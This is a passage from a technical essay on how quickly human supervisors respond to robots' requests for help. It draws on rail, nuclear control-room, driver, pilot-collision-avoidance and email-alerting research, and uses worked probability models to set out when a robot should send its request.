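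The longest chain of steps added up to 18.6 seconds. Of the 30 steps in the analysis, 24 were visual or mental and only four were hand movements. Pressing the alarm acknowledgement key faster would not have shortened the total, because that step was not part of the longest chain. The result assumes the signaller tried to change a signal before sending a stop message. When Stanton and Baber reversed that order, the total rose to about 24 seconds. They kept the shorter version because they wanted a minimum.

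The researchers concluded that the response was commendable. The evidence supports calling it reasonable, but the close agreement between 17, 18 and 19 seconds is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers knew the answer in advance and their choice of which actions to include could change the total by several seconds. The range from the 13 studies would also have made a 60-second response look normal.

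Lord Cullen accepted that the signaller could not have prevented the crash by responding faster. The alert came too late. When even a reasonable response time is too long to prevent an accident, the remedy is an earlier alert or an automatic safeguard.

The next table lists the measured times with their start and end points. None of these times comes from a remote supervisor answering a robot's request.

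| Operator | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a decision-aid robot | Robot gives its advice | Person chooses armour | Means of 0.7 and 3.0 s in the two fitted states |
| Driver of a partly automated car | Request or hazard | Driver resumes control | 2.7 s on average |
| Control-room operator or pilot in an experiment | Alarm | Alarm accepted | 2 to 9 s, adding up stages |
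| Control-room operator or pilot in an experiment | Alarm | Problem corrected | 17 to 90 s, adding up stages |
| Signaller at Ladbroke Grove | First alarm | Signaller's response | About 18 s |

### What makes responses faster or slower

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took longer to resume control if a second task needed their eyes, and longer still if they were holding a device. A supervisor who sorts photographs also has a visual task, but usually has one hand near the controls. By analogy, sorting should delay noticing and understanding an alert more than it delays placing the waypoint.

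Drivers responded faster to alerts they could hear or feel than to purely visual ones. At Ladbroke Grove, however, the same "tweet" announced all four categories of alarm, so the signaller knew from the sound that something had happened but had to search a screen to find out what. A distinct sound for a robot in danger could reduce that searching, as long as the supervisor has only a few sounds to learn.

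Showing what a robot is about to do can also help people catch its mistakes. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to watch a robot move objects onto plates and to say "stop" if it did something wrong. The robot's head had eyes on a screen, and in one condition they also showed a reflection of whatever the robot was attending to, such as the bottle it was about to pick up. When the robot chose the wrong object, people took an average of 5.52 seconds to say "stop" with ordinary eyes and 4.66 seconds with the reflections.

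The robot's movements followed the same timetable in both conditions, so the 0.86-second difference is due to the display. The standard deviation also fell, from 2.77 to 1.85 seconds, which suggests fewer very late interruptions, although the far tail can't be inferred from a standard deviation. Participants watched a single robot for a few minutes and had no second task. They received no alert, so Krüger and colleagues measured how quickly people noticed an error for themselves.

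Better displays don't always help. In the formaldehyde plant, ranking the alarms by priority didn't significantly change reaction or response times in the two simpler faults. Moving written procedures from paper to the screen shortened response times in the first fault (p = 0.029), but that was one of 31 comparisons between the same two groups, and one or two such results would be expected by chance. The AI system clearly sped up operators in the simpler faults, but it didn't significantly improve reaction time or error rate during the flood of alarms.

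False alarms make people slower to act on real ones. Stanton and Baber cite earlier research by Getty and colleagues, who found that responses slowed considerably once fewer than a quarter of alarms were genuine. Only about 1% of a railway signaller's alarms require action. Waiting for a second sign of trouble is therefore sensible, because it avoids stopping trains unnecessarily, but it delays the response to the rare emergency.

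A supervisor can learn the same habit from a robot that sends an alert after every short pause and then frees itself nine times out of ten. The engineer may have intended the early alerts to give the supervisor more time to respond, but the supervisor could use up that time by waiting. This follows from the research on alarms and still needs to be tested with supervisors of robots. CSIRO's later work on a learned policy for requests is relevant because such a policy is designed to avoid requests when help isn't needed.

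Experience can shorten or lengthen response times. Drivers who had already done one takeover in an experiment were faster at the next. Yet in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, the 11 novices stepped in before the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced users, who were waiting to see whether the robot could manage on its own. People carry out the steps of a response faster with practice, but as they get to know a robot they also learn when they can leave it alone.

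The novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot standing still near a wall. They acted sooner, but the robot covered more ground after help from intermediate and experienced users. Experienced users directed their waypoints away from where the robot had failed, while others often sent it on detours or back into trouble. Novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced users and well above the intermediate group's 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 people gave these ratings.

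The difference in timing was statistically significant, but the analysis treated each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people. That makes the result look more certain than it is, especially with only five experienced users. Differences between the four maps accounted for about four times as much of the variation as expertise did.

If the published analysis used times in seconds, it implies a standard deviation of roughly 110 seconds in when people intervened, even among people of the same level in the same map. The fitted response times to a robot's advice had a spread of only a few seconds. These interventions were unprompted, so an ex-Gaussian fitted to their times would model people's judgement of when help was due, and a τ of a minute or more would be weak evidence of how fast the same people answer an alert.

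### Why the time available matters most

Drivers take over faster when the situation is more urgent, according to Zhang and colleagues. Urgency complicates the modelling more than the other influences do. An engineer can fit separate distributions for quiet and busy periods, or for novices and experts, but urgency depends partly on when the robot requests help. The timing of a request can therefore change the response-time distribution used to choose that timing.

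People under time pressure can respond sooner by working faster, for example by checking the map once instead of twice, or by not putting the response off. A supervisor who has 60 seconds may finish the current photograph first, while one who has 10 seconds drops it immediately. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish how quickly drivers are able to take over from how quickly they are motivated to.

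High stakes can slow people's responses when a decision isn't urgent. In the search for gunmen, participants were more likely to enter the slower state when the robot recommended light armour, which could lead to injury. Akash and colleagues attribute this to more careful thought about the riskier choice. Participants had reason to take longer, since the delay didn't increase the danger. A supervisor deciding whether to drive a robot along a cliff edge may likewise take longer because a mistake would be serious, unless the robot is already sliding.

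Some of the apparent effect of urgency can also come from the way researchers record times. Suppose the invented supervisor with μ = 3, σ = 0.8 and τ = 4 responds no faster when the deadline is shorter. If every event ends after 24 seconds, the responses that arrive in time average 6.9 seconds. If every event ends after 8 seconds, they average only 4.9 seconds, because the average leaves out the 29% of responses that would have come later. Researchers who compare response times under different deadlines therefore have to include the unanswered events as censored responses.

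When people adapt to the deadline, a distribution measured under one deadline gives wrong predictions for another. Suppose a supervisor has μ = 3, σ = 0.8 and τ = 2 seconds when the lead time is 8 seconds, and so misses 9% of requests. The engineer decides to send requests earlier. The next table compares two cases: τ stays at 2 seconds, or the supervisor relaxes and τ remains a quarter of the lead time.

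| Lead time | Missed if τ stays at 2 s | Missed if τ is a quarter of the lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 9% | 9% |
| 16 s | 0.16% | 4% |
| 32 s | About 1 in 2 million | 2.7% |

With a lead time of 16 seconds, the engineer expects the supervisor to miss about one request in 600, but the supervisor misses one in 25. If τ kept growing in proportion to lead time, the share of missed requests would never fall below 1.8%, however early the robot asked. If τ grew even faster, asking earlier could increase the share missed. With a τ of 6 seconds at a lead time of 16, the supervisor would miss 12% of requests, more than at 8 seconds. These figures are invented, and no supervisor is likely to keep slowing down in proportion forever. But they show that the share missed depends heavily on how τ changes with lead time, which an engineer would have to measure.

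Conversely, a log that contains only routine requests, which supervisors answered when convenient, will overstate how long they take to respond in emergencies. The robot would then ask for help sooner than necessary and interrupt them more often. If those interruptions are needless, the supervisors may learn to put off their answers, and the next log would show even slower times.

One way to include urgency in the model is to let τ depend on the lead time L:

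ln τ = a + b · ln L

If b = 0, the lead time has no effect on τ, and if b = 1, τ grows in proportion to it, as in the right-hand column of the table. μ can have its own equation, since a supervisor in a hurry may also speed up the ordinary steps. Estimating b requires responses under several lead times, which the engineer should vary at random. In ordinary operation, short lead times tend to come with particular kinds of trouble, such as slopes, so the engineer could mistake the difficulty of the event for the effect of urgency.

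A supervisor's response time depends on how much time he thinks he has. The signaller at Ladbroke Grove had 21 seconds between the first alarm and the collision, but he expected from experience that the train would stop. A supervisor may respond slowly to "robot stopped" even when the robot is about to tip over, but might respond quickly to "tipping over in 20 seconds". The log should therefore record both the deadline and what the supervisor could see of it. A countdown would show supervisors the actual deadline if the robot's forecast is accurate, but they might also learn to wait until the last few seconds, so an experiment should compare the whole distribution of response times with and without a countdown.

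## Can the supervisor respond before the event is over?

After a request for intervention, a supervisor responds in time if the response time is shorter than the resolution time, which is the time left until the event ends. Engineers can calculate the probability of this from the distributions of the two times, but not from their averages. The robot calculations below use assumed distributions. Analysts of nuclear control rooms have made the same comparison since the 1980s using times recorded from crews in simulators, and their experience shows where the method goes wrong.

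### Fixed and uncertain deadlines

Suppose the tunnel robot will tip over D seconds after the alert. Sending the supervisor's command over the network and carrying it out takes d seconds, so the lead time is D − d. If F is the cumulative probability of a response, as before, the chance of being in time is

P(in time) = F(D − d)

The invented supervisor with μ = 3, σ = 0.8 and τ = 4 seconds has a probability of F(10) = 0.82 of responding within a 10-second deadline if there is no delay. A delay of 2 seconds lowers this probability to F(8) = 0.71.

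A robot rarely knows D exactly. If the resolution time R has density f_R, the chance of being in time is the average of F over all the values R might take:

P(in time) = ∫ F(r − d) · f_R(r) dr

This integral has a simple solution when R is independent of the response time T and the event ends at a constant rate k per second, so that R is exponential with mean 1/k. A constant rate could suit a robot that keeps trying to free itself with the same chance of success each time, but it would not suit one sliding towards an edge at a steady speed.

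Leave out the delay at first. A response at time t wins if the event lasts longer than t, which has probability exp(−kt). The chance of winning is therefore the average of exp(−kT). Because T is the sum of two independent delays, N and E, this average splits into two factors:

P(in time) = average of exp(−kN) × average of exp(−kE)

For the normal delay, completing the square gives

−kn − (n−μ)²/(2σ²) = −(n−μ+kσ²)²/(2σ²) − kμ + k²σ²/2

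The first term on the right belongs to a normal density, whose total area is 1, so the first factor is exp(−kμ + k²σ²/2). For the exponential delay,

∫ (1/τ) · exp(−x/τ) · exp(−kx) dx = 1/(1 + kτ), for x from 0 to ∞

Multiplying the two factors gives

P(in time) = exp(−kμ + k²σ²/2) / (1 + kτ)

Adding a fixed delay d multiplies the result by exp(−kd). The normally distributed delay can be negative in this formula, which matters only if μ is small compared with σ.

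With a mean resolution time of 10 seconds (k = 0.1), the supervisor responds before the event is over with probability 0.53, compared with 0.82 for a fixed deadline of 10 seconds. The 0.53 is the probability that the event outlasts the normally distributed part of the supervisor's delay (0.74) multiplied by the probability that it then outlasts the exponential part (0.71).

The difference comes from the events that end early:

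| Event lasts | Share of events | Supervisor responds in time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 s | 63% | 29% |
| More than 10 s | 37% | 95% |
| All events | 100% | 53% |

Long events can't make up for the responses that come too late in short ones. A supervisor's chance of responding in time is at most 18 percentage points higher for a one-minute event than for a 10-second event, but it is 81 points lower for a 2-second event than for a 10-second one.

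### Why averages mislead

The supervisor takes 7 seconds to respond on average, and the average event lasts 10 seconds, so comparing the averages suggests 3 seconds to spare. That margin is the same in every row of the next table.

| Resolution time, always 10 s on average | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10 s | 82% |
| Anywhere from 5 to 15 s, equally likely | 77% |
| Exponential | 53% |
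| 2 s half the time, 18 s the other half | 49% |

The average response time can also make a supervisor look too slow, because a few very slow responses raise it. With a fixed deadline of 6.5 seconds, the average response comes half a second late, but the supervisor still answers 57% of requests in time.

A late response isn't always harmful, because the robot may free itself first. Suppose the rate at which the event ends, 0.1 per second, is the sum of 0.07 for the robot freeing itself and 0.03 for it tipping over. Of 100 alerts, the supervisor then answers 53 in time, the robot frees itself first in 33, and it tips over first in 14. Counting all 47 late responses as failures would overstate the harm more than threefold.

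### What a robot can infer from silence

Once the normal delay is over, the expected remaining wait under the ex-Gaussian stays at τ, here 4 seconds. If the event's duration is also exponential and the event is still going on, the chance that the supervisor responds before it ends settles at 1/(1 + kτ), or 71%. This is higher than the 53% at the start because the event has already lasted through the early seconds, when the supervisor was very unlikely to respond.

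In the ex-Gaussian model, every alert eventually gets an answer, so a robot that relied on the model alone would never stop waiting for one.

Let a be the chance, before the alert, that nobody will answer at all. After s seconds of silence, Bayes' rule changes it to

P(absent | silence) = a / (a + (1 − a) · (1 − F(s)))

An absent supervisor is always silent, while one who is present stays silent for s seconds with probability 1 − F(s). With a = 10%, the results are:

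| Silence so far | Chance that the supervisor is absent | Chance of an answer in the next 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10% | 34% |
| 5 s | 15% | 60% |
| 10 s | 39% | 44% |
| 15 s | 69% | 22% |
| 20 s | 88% | 8% |

The chance of an answer rises at first, as the normal delay passes, and then falls. If the supervisor hasn't answered after 15 seconds and the robot has only 5 seconds left, the ex-Gaussian alone gives a 71% chance of help in time. Allowing for the possibility that the supervisor is absent reduces that to 22%, which is a reason to alert a second person or to use a safe stop if the robot has one.

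The odds of absence double about every 2.8 seconds in this example, or every τ · ln 2 in general. The starting chance of absence therefore shifts when the robot should act, but not by much. If the supervisor is absent for only 1% of alerts, the chance of absence after 15 seconds without a response is 17%, and it reaches 69% about 10 seconds later than with the earlier starting chance.

An error in τ can matter as much. If a busy afternoon has raised the supervisor's τ to 8 seconds, the true chance of absence after 15 seconds is 33%, and the robot may call a colleague to a desk where someone is already working on the problem. A button that marks an alert as seen would help, because a single click rules out absence even when the supervisor takes much longer to set the waypoint.

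### Time required and time available in nuclear plants

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task that a plant's safety depends on. The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model, from the 1980s, estimates the risk that a control-room crew will finish such a task too late. It covers the time needed to notice a problem, diagnose it and decide what to do, so analysts subtract the time needed to carry out the action from the time available.

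The model divides the time t by the crews' median response time M, and gives the probability that a crew has still not responded as

P(no response by t) = exp(−((t/M − B)/A)^C), for t/M above B

Its main assumption is that this relative time follows one of three curves, depending on the kind of thinking the task requires. "Skill" means a practised, almost automatic response, "rule" means following a known procedure, and "knowledge" means working out an unfamiliar problem. The last two columns follow from the formula.

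| Behaviour | A | B | C | No response by twice the median | No response by three times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Rule | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 12% | 3% |
| Knowledge | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 19% | 8% |

Analysts also adjust the median for the crew's experience, the level of stress and the quality of the displays. The curves are Weibull distributions with a shifted start. For rule-based and knowledge-based behavior, the shape parameter C is below 1, so the longer a crew has gone without responding, the less likely it is to respond in the next moment and the longer the expected remaining wait. This differs from the ex-Gaussian.

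*A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared the model with timings from a full-scale plant simulator. The timings agreed with the model's basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to the analyst's choice of behaviour type. In the table, the chance of no response at three times the median is about ninety times higher for a task classed as "rule" than for one classed as "skill". The paper also describes doubts about how analysts estimate the median, especially when they apply simulator timings to a real plant.

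Both criticisms would apply to a robot's supervisor. Placing a waypoint may be a matter of skill for an expert in an open tunnel but of knowledge for a novice in a cluttered one. A supervisor in an experiment also knows that something is about to go wrong.

A later version of the model, HCR/ORE, replaced the three curves with a lognormal distribution and is still in use. Kancev and Hausherr (2025) compare it with another established method for estimating human error in a new risk model of the Swiss plant Gösgen.

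The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current method treats both times as uncertain. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022), the NRC defines the probability of running out of time as

P_t = P(time required > time available) = ∫ (1 − F_req(t)) · f_avail(t) dt

where F_req is the cumulative probability for the time required and f_avail is the density of the time available. This is the chance of losing the race described above. A second probability, P_c, covers mistakes made when there is enough time, and the total is 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t). A supervisor who answers at once but sends the robot into a wall would count under P_c.

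The time required ends when the plant reaches the condition that counts as success. If operators have to cool a reactor to a certain temperature, it includes the time to open the valve and the hours of cooling that follow. For a robot, the equivalent is the supervisor's response time plus the delay d.

The NRC counts the time available from when the cue has appeared and the operators have acknowledged it. An engineer who used this starting point for robots would have to subtract the supervisor's delay in noticing the alert from the time available. If the delay were left out of both the time available and the time required to respond, the comparison would omit what may be the longest and most variable part of the response.

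The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required because it fitted crews' completion times in simulators better than the exponential, Weibull and truncated normal distributions. Analysts with only one estimate can use it as the median and set the shape parameter (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time) to 0.28. The 95th percentile is then 1.585 times the median.

*InSight-R* (2025), a framework for finding risks in the displays of digital control rooms, treats 0.28 as a constant for nuclear operations. The NRC, however, warns that the value comes from actions inside the control room and may be too optimistic for work outside it.

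The nuclear spread would be far too small for the invented supervisor, whose 95th percentile is about 2.6 times the median. An engineer who combined the supervisor's median of 5.9 seconds with that spread would expect 99% of responses within about 11.2 seconds, but 13% would come later. The plant is a control-room crew's main job, whereas the supervisor is sorting photographs.

The NRC also warns that entering the time available as a single number makes P_t too low. Suppose the time required has a median of 30 minutes and a shape parameter of 0.28. With exactly 45 minutes available, P_t is 7%. If the time available is lognormal with a median of 45 minutes and a shape parameter of 0.2, the difference between the logarithms of the two times is normal, and

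P_t = Φ(ln(30/45) / √(0.28² + 0.2²)) = 12%

Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that a single value for either time hides the variation between crews and between plant conditions. They propose starting from a distribution of recorded completion times and adjusting it for the circumstances of the task.

The warning has an exception for very short deadlines. The invented supervisor meets a fixed deadline of 2 seconds only 1% of the time. If the deadline is 1 second half the time and 3 seconds the other half, the chance rises to almost 4%, because the supervisor's fastest responses can meet the 3-second deadline. Uncertainty about the deadline can therefore help when a response would usually be too late, although it hurts when a response would usually be in time.

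The NRC accepts the method for assessments that support its regulatory decisions. According to Hunter, Pan and colleagues, its staff have begun to use it and are exploring whether it should replace an older method for assessing events at plants. One NRC application has a timescale close to that of a robot's alert. In a "see-and-flee" scenario in a confined space, NRC analysts compare a normal distribution of the time people need with the 60 seconds available. A normal distribution may be adequate for people who notice the danger at once, but it would understate the risk if some of them notice late.

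The method still has limited data behind it. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that it relies on expert judgement and empirical rules, and that advanced plants have produced little operational data to check them against. They propose simulating the operator's thinking instead. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a two-and-a-half-hour workshop with six experts, held as part of an NRC-funded review of how analysts estimate the two times. The experts discussed good practice but did not supply numbers. Robot engineers can therefore be more confident in using the equation than in using its parameters.

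### Drivers and collision warnings

Simulations of collision warnings make the same comparison in seconds. Malinverno, Avino and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance*, simulated two unregulated road junctions. Cars and pedestrians' phones sent their positions to a server ten times a second, and the server alerted any pair on a collision course. The time left for braking was

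time from first alert to crash − system delay − driver's reaction time

The alert came too late if the car could not stop in the time left. Processing in the car took 0.4 seconds. The reaction time was 1 second for every human driver and zero for an automated car.

An average of 14% of collisions were detected too late with human drivers, compared with none with automated cars. The one second of reaction time accounts for the whole difference, although a timely first alert typically came about 10 seconds before the crash. One second can't decide the outcome when 10 are available, so the late cases must have had much less warning. As in the race between supervisor and robot, short events caused the failures, and the typical warning time doesn't reveal them.

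For cars travelling at about 50 km/h, Malinverno and colleagues found that alerts issued 3 seconds or less before the expected impact were useless. The calculation is consistent with this. An alert at 3 seconds leaves the driver 1.6 seconds to brake after the delays, and stopping in that time takes a deceleration of 8.7 metres per second squared, close to the limit for a car on a dry road. An alert at 4 seconds leaves 2.6 seconds, so the driver can brake much more gently, but a driver who took 2 seconds to react would again have only 1.6 seconds to brake.

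Because every simulated driver reacts after 1 second, the 14% does not account for slow or distracted drivers. Replacing the constant with a distribution of reaction times would lower the chance of stopping in some cases and raise it in others. The effect on the total depends on how many alerts leave a margin of only a second or two.

Earlier warnings came with many false alerts. More than 60% of the alerts about other cars, and about 80% of those about pedestrians, concerned collisions that would not have happened. Many of these were still near misses. In 60% of the false alerts between cars, the vehicles came within 2.3 metres of each other. The researchers point out that too many warnings may lead drivers to ignore later ones, which would lengthen the reaction time that the simulation holds fixed.

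### When the two times are related

The closed form assumes that the supervisor's response time is independent of the event's duration. But supervisors may respond faster to events that look urgent, which would make short events less dangerous than the formula suggests. A cluttered passage, on the other hand, may both confuse the supervisor and get the robot into trouble sooner. Supervisors may also wait on purpose when they see the robot working itself free, in which case many of the events that end before they respond are harmless.

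In an invented example, half the events have a deadline of 6 seconds and half have one of 14. The supervisor's response times have μ = 3 and σ = 0.8 seconds throughout, with τ = 2 seconds for half the events and 6 seconds for the other half. The average response time is 7 seconds and the average deadline is 10, however the τ values are matched to the deadlines.

| Which events get the faster responses | Chance of being in time |
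|---|---|
| Those with the short deadline | 80% |
| Both kinds equally | 75% |
| Those with the long deadline | 69% |

An engineer can remove part of this error by calculating the chance separately for each kind of event, such as slopes and narrow passages, and averaging the results. The two times then have to be independent only within each kind.

One event may require several actions. *Assessing Crew Response Probability for a Sequence of Actions* (Vestrucci, 1989) calculates the chance that a crew completes a series of actions within one time limit. The method assumes that the actions are independent and adds their random durations by convolution, the same operation that combines the normal and exponential delays in the ex-Gaussian.

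Suppose the tunnel robot needs two interventions, one after the other, within 20 seconds, and the invented supervisor must respond separately to each. If the two response times are independent, the chance of finishing both in time is 86%. Giving each intervention its own 10-second limit would reduce that to 68%, because a quick first response could no longer leave more time for the second. If the second response always takes as long as the first, the chance with the shared 20-second limit is 82%. The NRC's guidance points to this kind of dependence in control rooms, where some crews work through a whole scenario faster than others, which leaves them more time for the later actions.

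We can't tell from ordinary logs whether response time and resolution time are independent, because the logs record only the earlier of the two. If the supervisor acts first, nobody learns when the event would have ended without help, and if the event ends first, the supervisor usually has no reason to respond. A model that assumes the two times are independent can reproduce any such log, even one from a supervisor whose response times depend strongly on the event.

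A simulator can supply the missing times. The engineer can run each event once without a supervisor to see when it ends, then repeat it with one. In some trials, the engineer can keep the robot stuck past the point where the event would usually end, to measure how long slow responses would have taken. The supervisor must not be able to tell which trials these are, or the extra time may itself change the response.

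## When should the robot send its request?

An early request is more likely to get an answer in time, but it is also more likely to be unnecessary, because the robot may free itself or the danger it predicted may never come. An engineer can assign penalties to late answers and unnecessary requests, then choose the moment with the lowest expected penalty. Designers of alerts for pilots, office workers and drivers have used similar reasoning. The penalties and times in the robot examples here are invented.

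### A stuck robot with 30 seconds to spare

Suppose a robot gets stuck at time 0 and frees itself at a constant rate k per second. If it is still stuck at time D, the damage is final. A request costs c, the damage costs H, and a response from the supervisor ends the problem at once. The robot plans to ask after s seconds if it is still stuck. Its expected cost is

C(s) = c · exp(−ks) + H · exp(−kD) · (1 − F(D − s))

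The first term is the cost of interrupting, multiplied by the chance that the robot is still stuck at time s and sends the request. The second is the cost of a late or missing response. Damage occurs only if the robot fails to free itself by time D and the supervisor fails to respond within the lead time, D − s. The formula treats these two failures as independent.

Let the robot free itself after 20 seconds on average (k = 0.05), with D = 30 seconds, c = 1 and H = 100. The supervisor has μ = 3, σ = 0.8 and τ = 4 seconds, as before. The chance that the robot would stay stuck for the full 30 seconds is exp(−1.5), or 22%, so

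C(s) = exp(−0.05s) + 22.3 · (1 − F(30 − s))

| Robot asks after | Chance that it sends a request | Chance of damage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 0.03% | 1.03 |
| 6.7 s | 72% | 0.14% | 0.86 |
| 11.0 s | 58% | 0.42% | 0.99 |
| 15 s | 47% | 1.1% | 1.61 |
| 20 s | 37% | 4.0% | 4.32 |
| Never | 0% | 22% | 22.3 |

The best moment to ask is about 6.7 seconds after the robot gets stuck. Even then, 69% of the requests come from robots that would have freed themselves before the deadline, so a high share of needless requests doesn't prove that a robot asks too early.

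Asking at the best time reduces the loss by only 0.17 compared with asking immediately, while the loss from asking at 20 seconds is five times that from asking at 6.7 seconds. An engineer who is unsure of the numbers should therefore lean towards asking early.

The shape of the response-time distribution also affects when the robot should ask. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts the best moment at about 11.0 seconds, with an expected cost of 0.61, but the true expected cost of asking then is 0.99. Asking then leaves 19 seconds of lead time. Under the normal model, about one response in 600 would be late, but the real share is one in 54. If an engineer ignored the variation and planned for a response after exactly 7 seconds, the robot would ask at 23 seconds and the expected cost would be 8.7.

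### What moves the best moment

While the robot is still stuck, each extra second of waiting has a 5% chance of making the request unnecessary. It also removes a second of lead time, which matters only if the robot stays stuck and the response would have come in exactly that second. The best moment is when the two effects balance:

k · c = H · exp(−kL) · f(L)

where L is the lead time, D − s. After the first few seconds, the ex-Gaussian density falls exponentially, which gives a simple solution:

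L = [ln(H/(c·k·τ)) + μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)] / (k + 1/τ)

In the example, L is 23.3 seconds. The deadline D doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the robot should ask when 23.3 seconds remain, whether the deadline is 30 or 60 seconds after it gets stuck. If it starts with less time than that, it should ask immediately, unless too little time is left for a request to be worthwhile.

The next table changes either τ or the cost of interruption and keeps everything else the same.

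| τ | Cost of a request | Best moment to ask | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 | 19.6 s | 0.39 |
| 2 s | 1 | 14.6 s | 0.53 |
| 4 s | 1 | 6.7 s | 0.86 |
| 6 s | 1 | 0.8 s | 1.25 |
| 8 s | 1 | At once | 1.77 |
| 4 s | 0.1 | At once | 0.13 |
| 4 s | 0.5 | 4.4 s | 0.48 |
| 4 s | 2 | 9.0 s | 1.53 |
| 4 s | 5 | 12.1 s | 3.28 |

Doubling the penalty for a request delays the best moment to send it by only 2.3 seconds, while doubling τ from 2 to 4 seconds brings that moment forward by almost 8 seconds. Measuring the tail well is therefore worth more effort than setting the exact penalty for an interruption. A moderate error in τ is tolerable, though. If the engineer knows only that τ is equally likely to be 3 or 5 seconds, the best moment moves from 6.7 to 6.0 seconds.

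Doubt about the danger, by contrast, is a reason to wait longer. If only half the robots that seem about to suffer damage really would, the expected damage is halved, and the robot should wait 2.3 seconds longer. A robot that frees itself twice as fast, in 10 seconds on average, should wait until 12.0 seconds.

### Aircraft that allow for slow pilots

Collision avoidance systems in aircraft tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) that TCAS, the system now mandatory on large aircraft, projects each possible manoeuvre as if the pilot will respond after exactly five seconds. Further rules let it strengthen or reverse its advice. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it. But its many hand-written rules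 are hard to change, and it produces many nuisance alerts in busy airspace.

Its successor, ACAS X, grew out of research that replaced the rules with an explicit calculation of costs. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, set the cost of a near collision at 1 and the cost of a first alert at 0.01, the same ratio as in the robot example. They set the cost of strengthening an instruction at 0.009 and the cost of reversing it at 0.01.

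They described each encounter as a Markov decision process, the same kind of step-by-step model that Akash and colleagues used, with steps of one second. The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. For each situation and each possible action, it calculates

expected cost = cost of the action now + average cost from the next second on

where the average covers everything that might happen next and assumes the cheapest action from then on. The value of waiting is part of this calculation, because "no alert now" is one of the actions and the system can still alert a second later.

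In the pilot model, a pilot who hasn't yet responded to a first instruction has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond at each one-second step. The first chance comes immediately, so the average delay is five seconds, which is also the delay assumed in TCAS. But about 13% of simulated pilots take more than 10 seconds, and about 5% take more than 15. The delay follows a discrete version of the exponential distribution, so it resembles an ex-Gaussian without the normal part.

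Because this chance is constant, the time since the alert doesn't affect what happens next. The computer only has to track which instruction is on display and what the pilot is doing, which keeps the calculation small. The simpler of two models had 13 combinations of instruction and response. Together with the aircraft's heights and vertical speeds, they made about 472,000 situations, and the computer calculated the costs in two and a half minutes. The other model, which allowed pilots to keep following an old instruction after it had changed, had 49 combinations and took eleven and a half minutes.

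If the chance of a response changed with every second of delay, the computer would need separate situations for each second. For the invented supervisor, an engineer could avoid most of these by assuming no response in the first three seconds and a constant 22% chance of one in each second after that. This roughly reproduces the ex-Gaussian's tail with only a few extra situations.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared the systems on half a million simulated encounters. The next table shows near collisions per million encounters when simulated pilots' responses varied according to the simpler model and when the pilots always responded on schedule.

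| System | Pilots vary | Pilots respond on schedule | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for varying pilots | 72 | 59 | 12.9% |
| Planned for a fixed delay | 140 | 58 | 11.5% |
| TCAS | 269 | 113 | 47.5% |

Planning for variation halved the number of near collisions when pilots' response times varied and made almost no difference when they didn't. It also slightly increased the number of alerts. This result is the best evidence here for modelling the whole distribution instead of the average, but it comes from simulation. The one-in-six chance was a modelling choice that matched the five-second average, and the first column shows the system tested on the pilot model used to design it. The system also had fewer near collisions than the fixed-delay version when pilots followed the other model (65 per million against 93).

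Real pilots don't always behave as models assume. The models in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) leave out pilots who do the opposite of what the system advises. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss) warns that simulations may underestimate the risk of collision if they ignore how the encounter itself affects pilots' responses. A robot's engineer would face the same problem if supervisors respond more slowly to confusing events.

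An engineer can use this method without knowing the true penalty for an alert. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the penalty from 0 to 1, plotted safety against the number of alerts, and suggested using the curve to find a penalty that meets a required level of safety. In the robot example, a request penalty of 1 leads to about 14 damaged robots per 10,000 events, a penalty of 2 to about 25, and a penalty of 5 to about 55. An engineer who can accept 25 would use a penalty of 2 and have the robot ask after 9.0 seconds.

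### Email alerts that allow for what the user is doing

The aircraft system applies the same penalty to a first alert whatever the pilot is doing. For a supervisor with a second task, the penalty should depend on what the supervisor is doing at that moment. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), which dates from 1999 and went online in 2013, describes how a computer could estimate this penalty before announcing a new email.

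Their method estimates the probability of each thing the user might be doing, such as writing, browsing or sitting in a meeting. The evidence includes the calendar, the sound in the room, the program in use, and keyboard and mouse activity. If state j has probability pⱼ and an alert in that state costs cⱼ, the expected cost of interrupting is

Σ pⱼ · cⱼ

An alert helps by getting the user to see a message sooner than they otherwise would. The method therefore calculates the benefit by multiplying the expected time until the user next checks their email unprompted by the rate at which the message loses value. The computer should alert the user when this benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting them.

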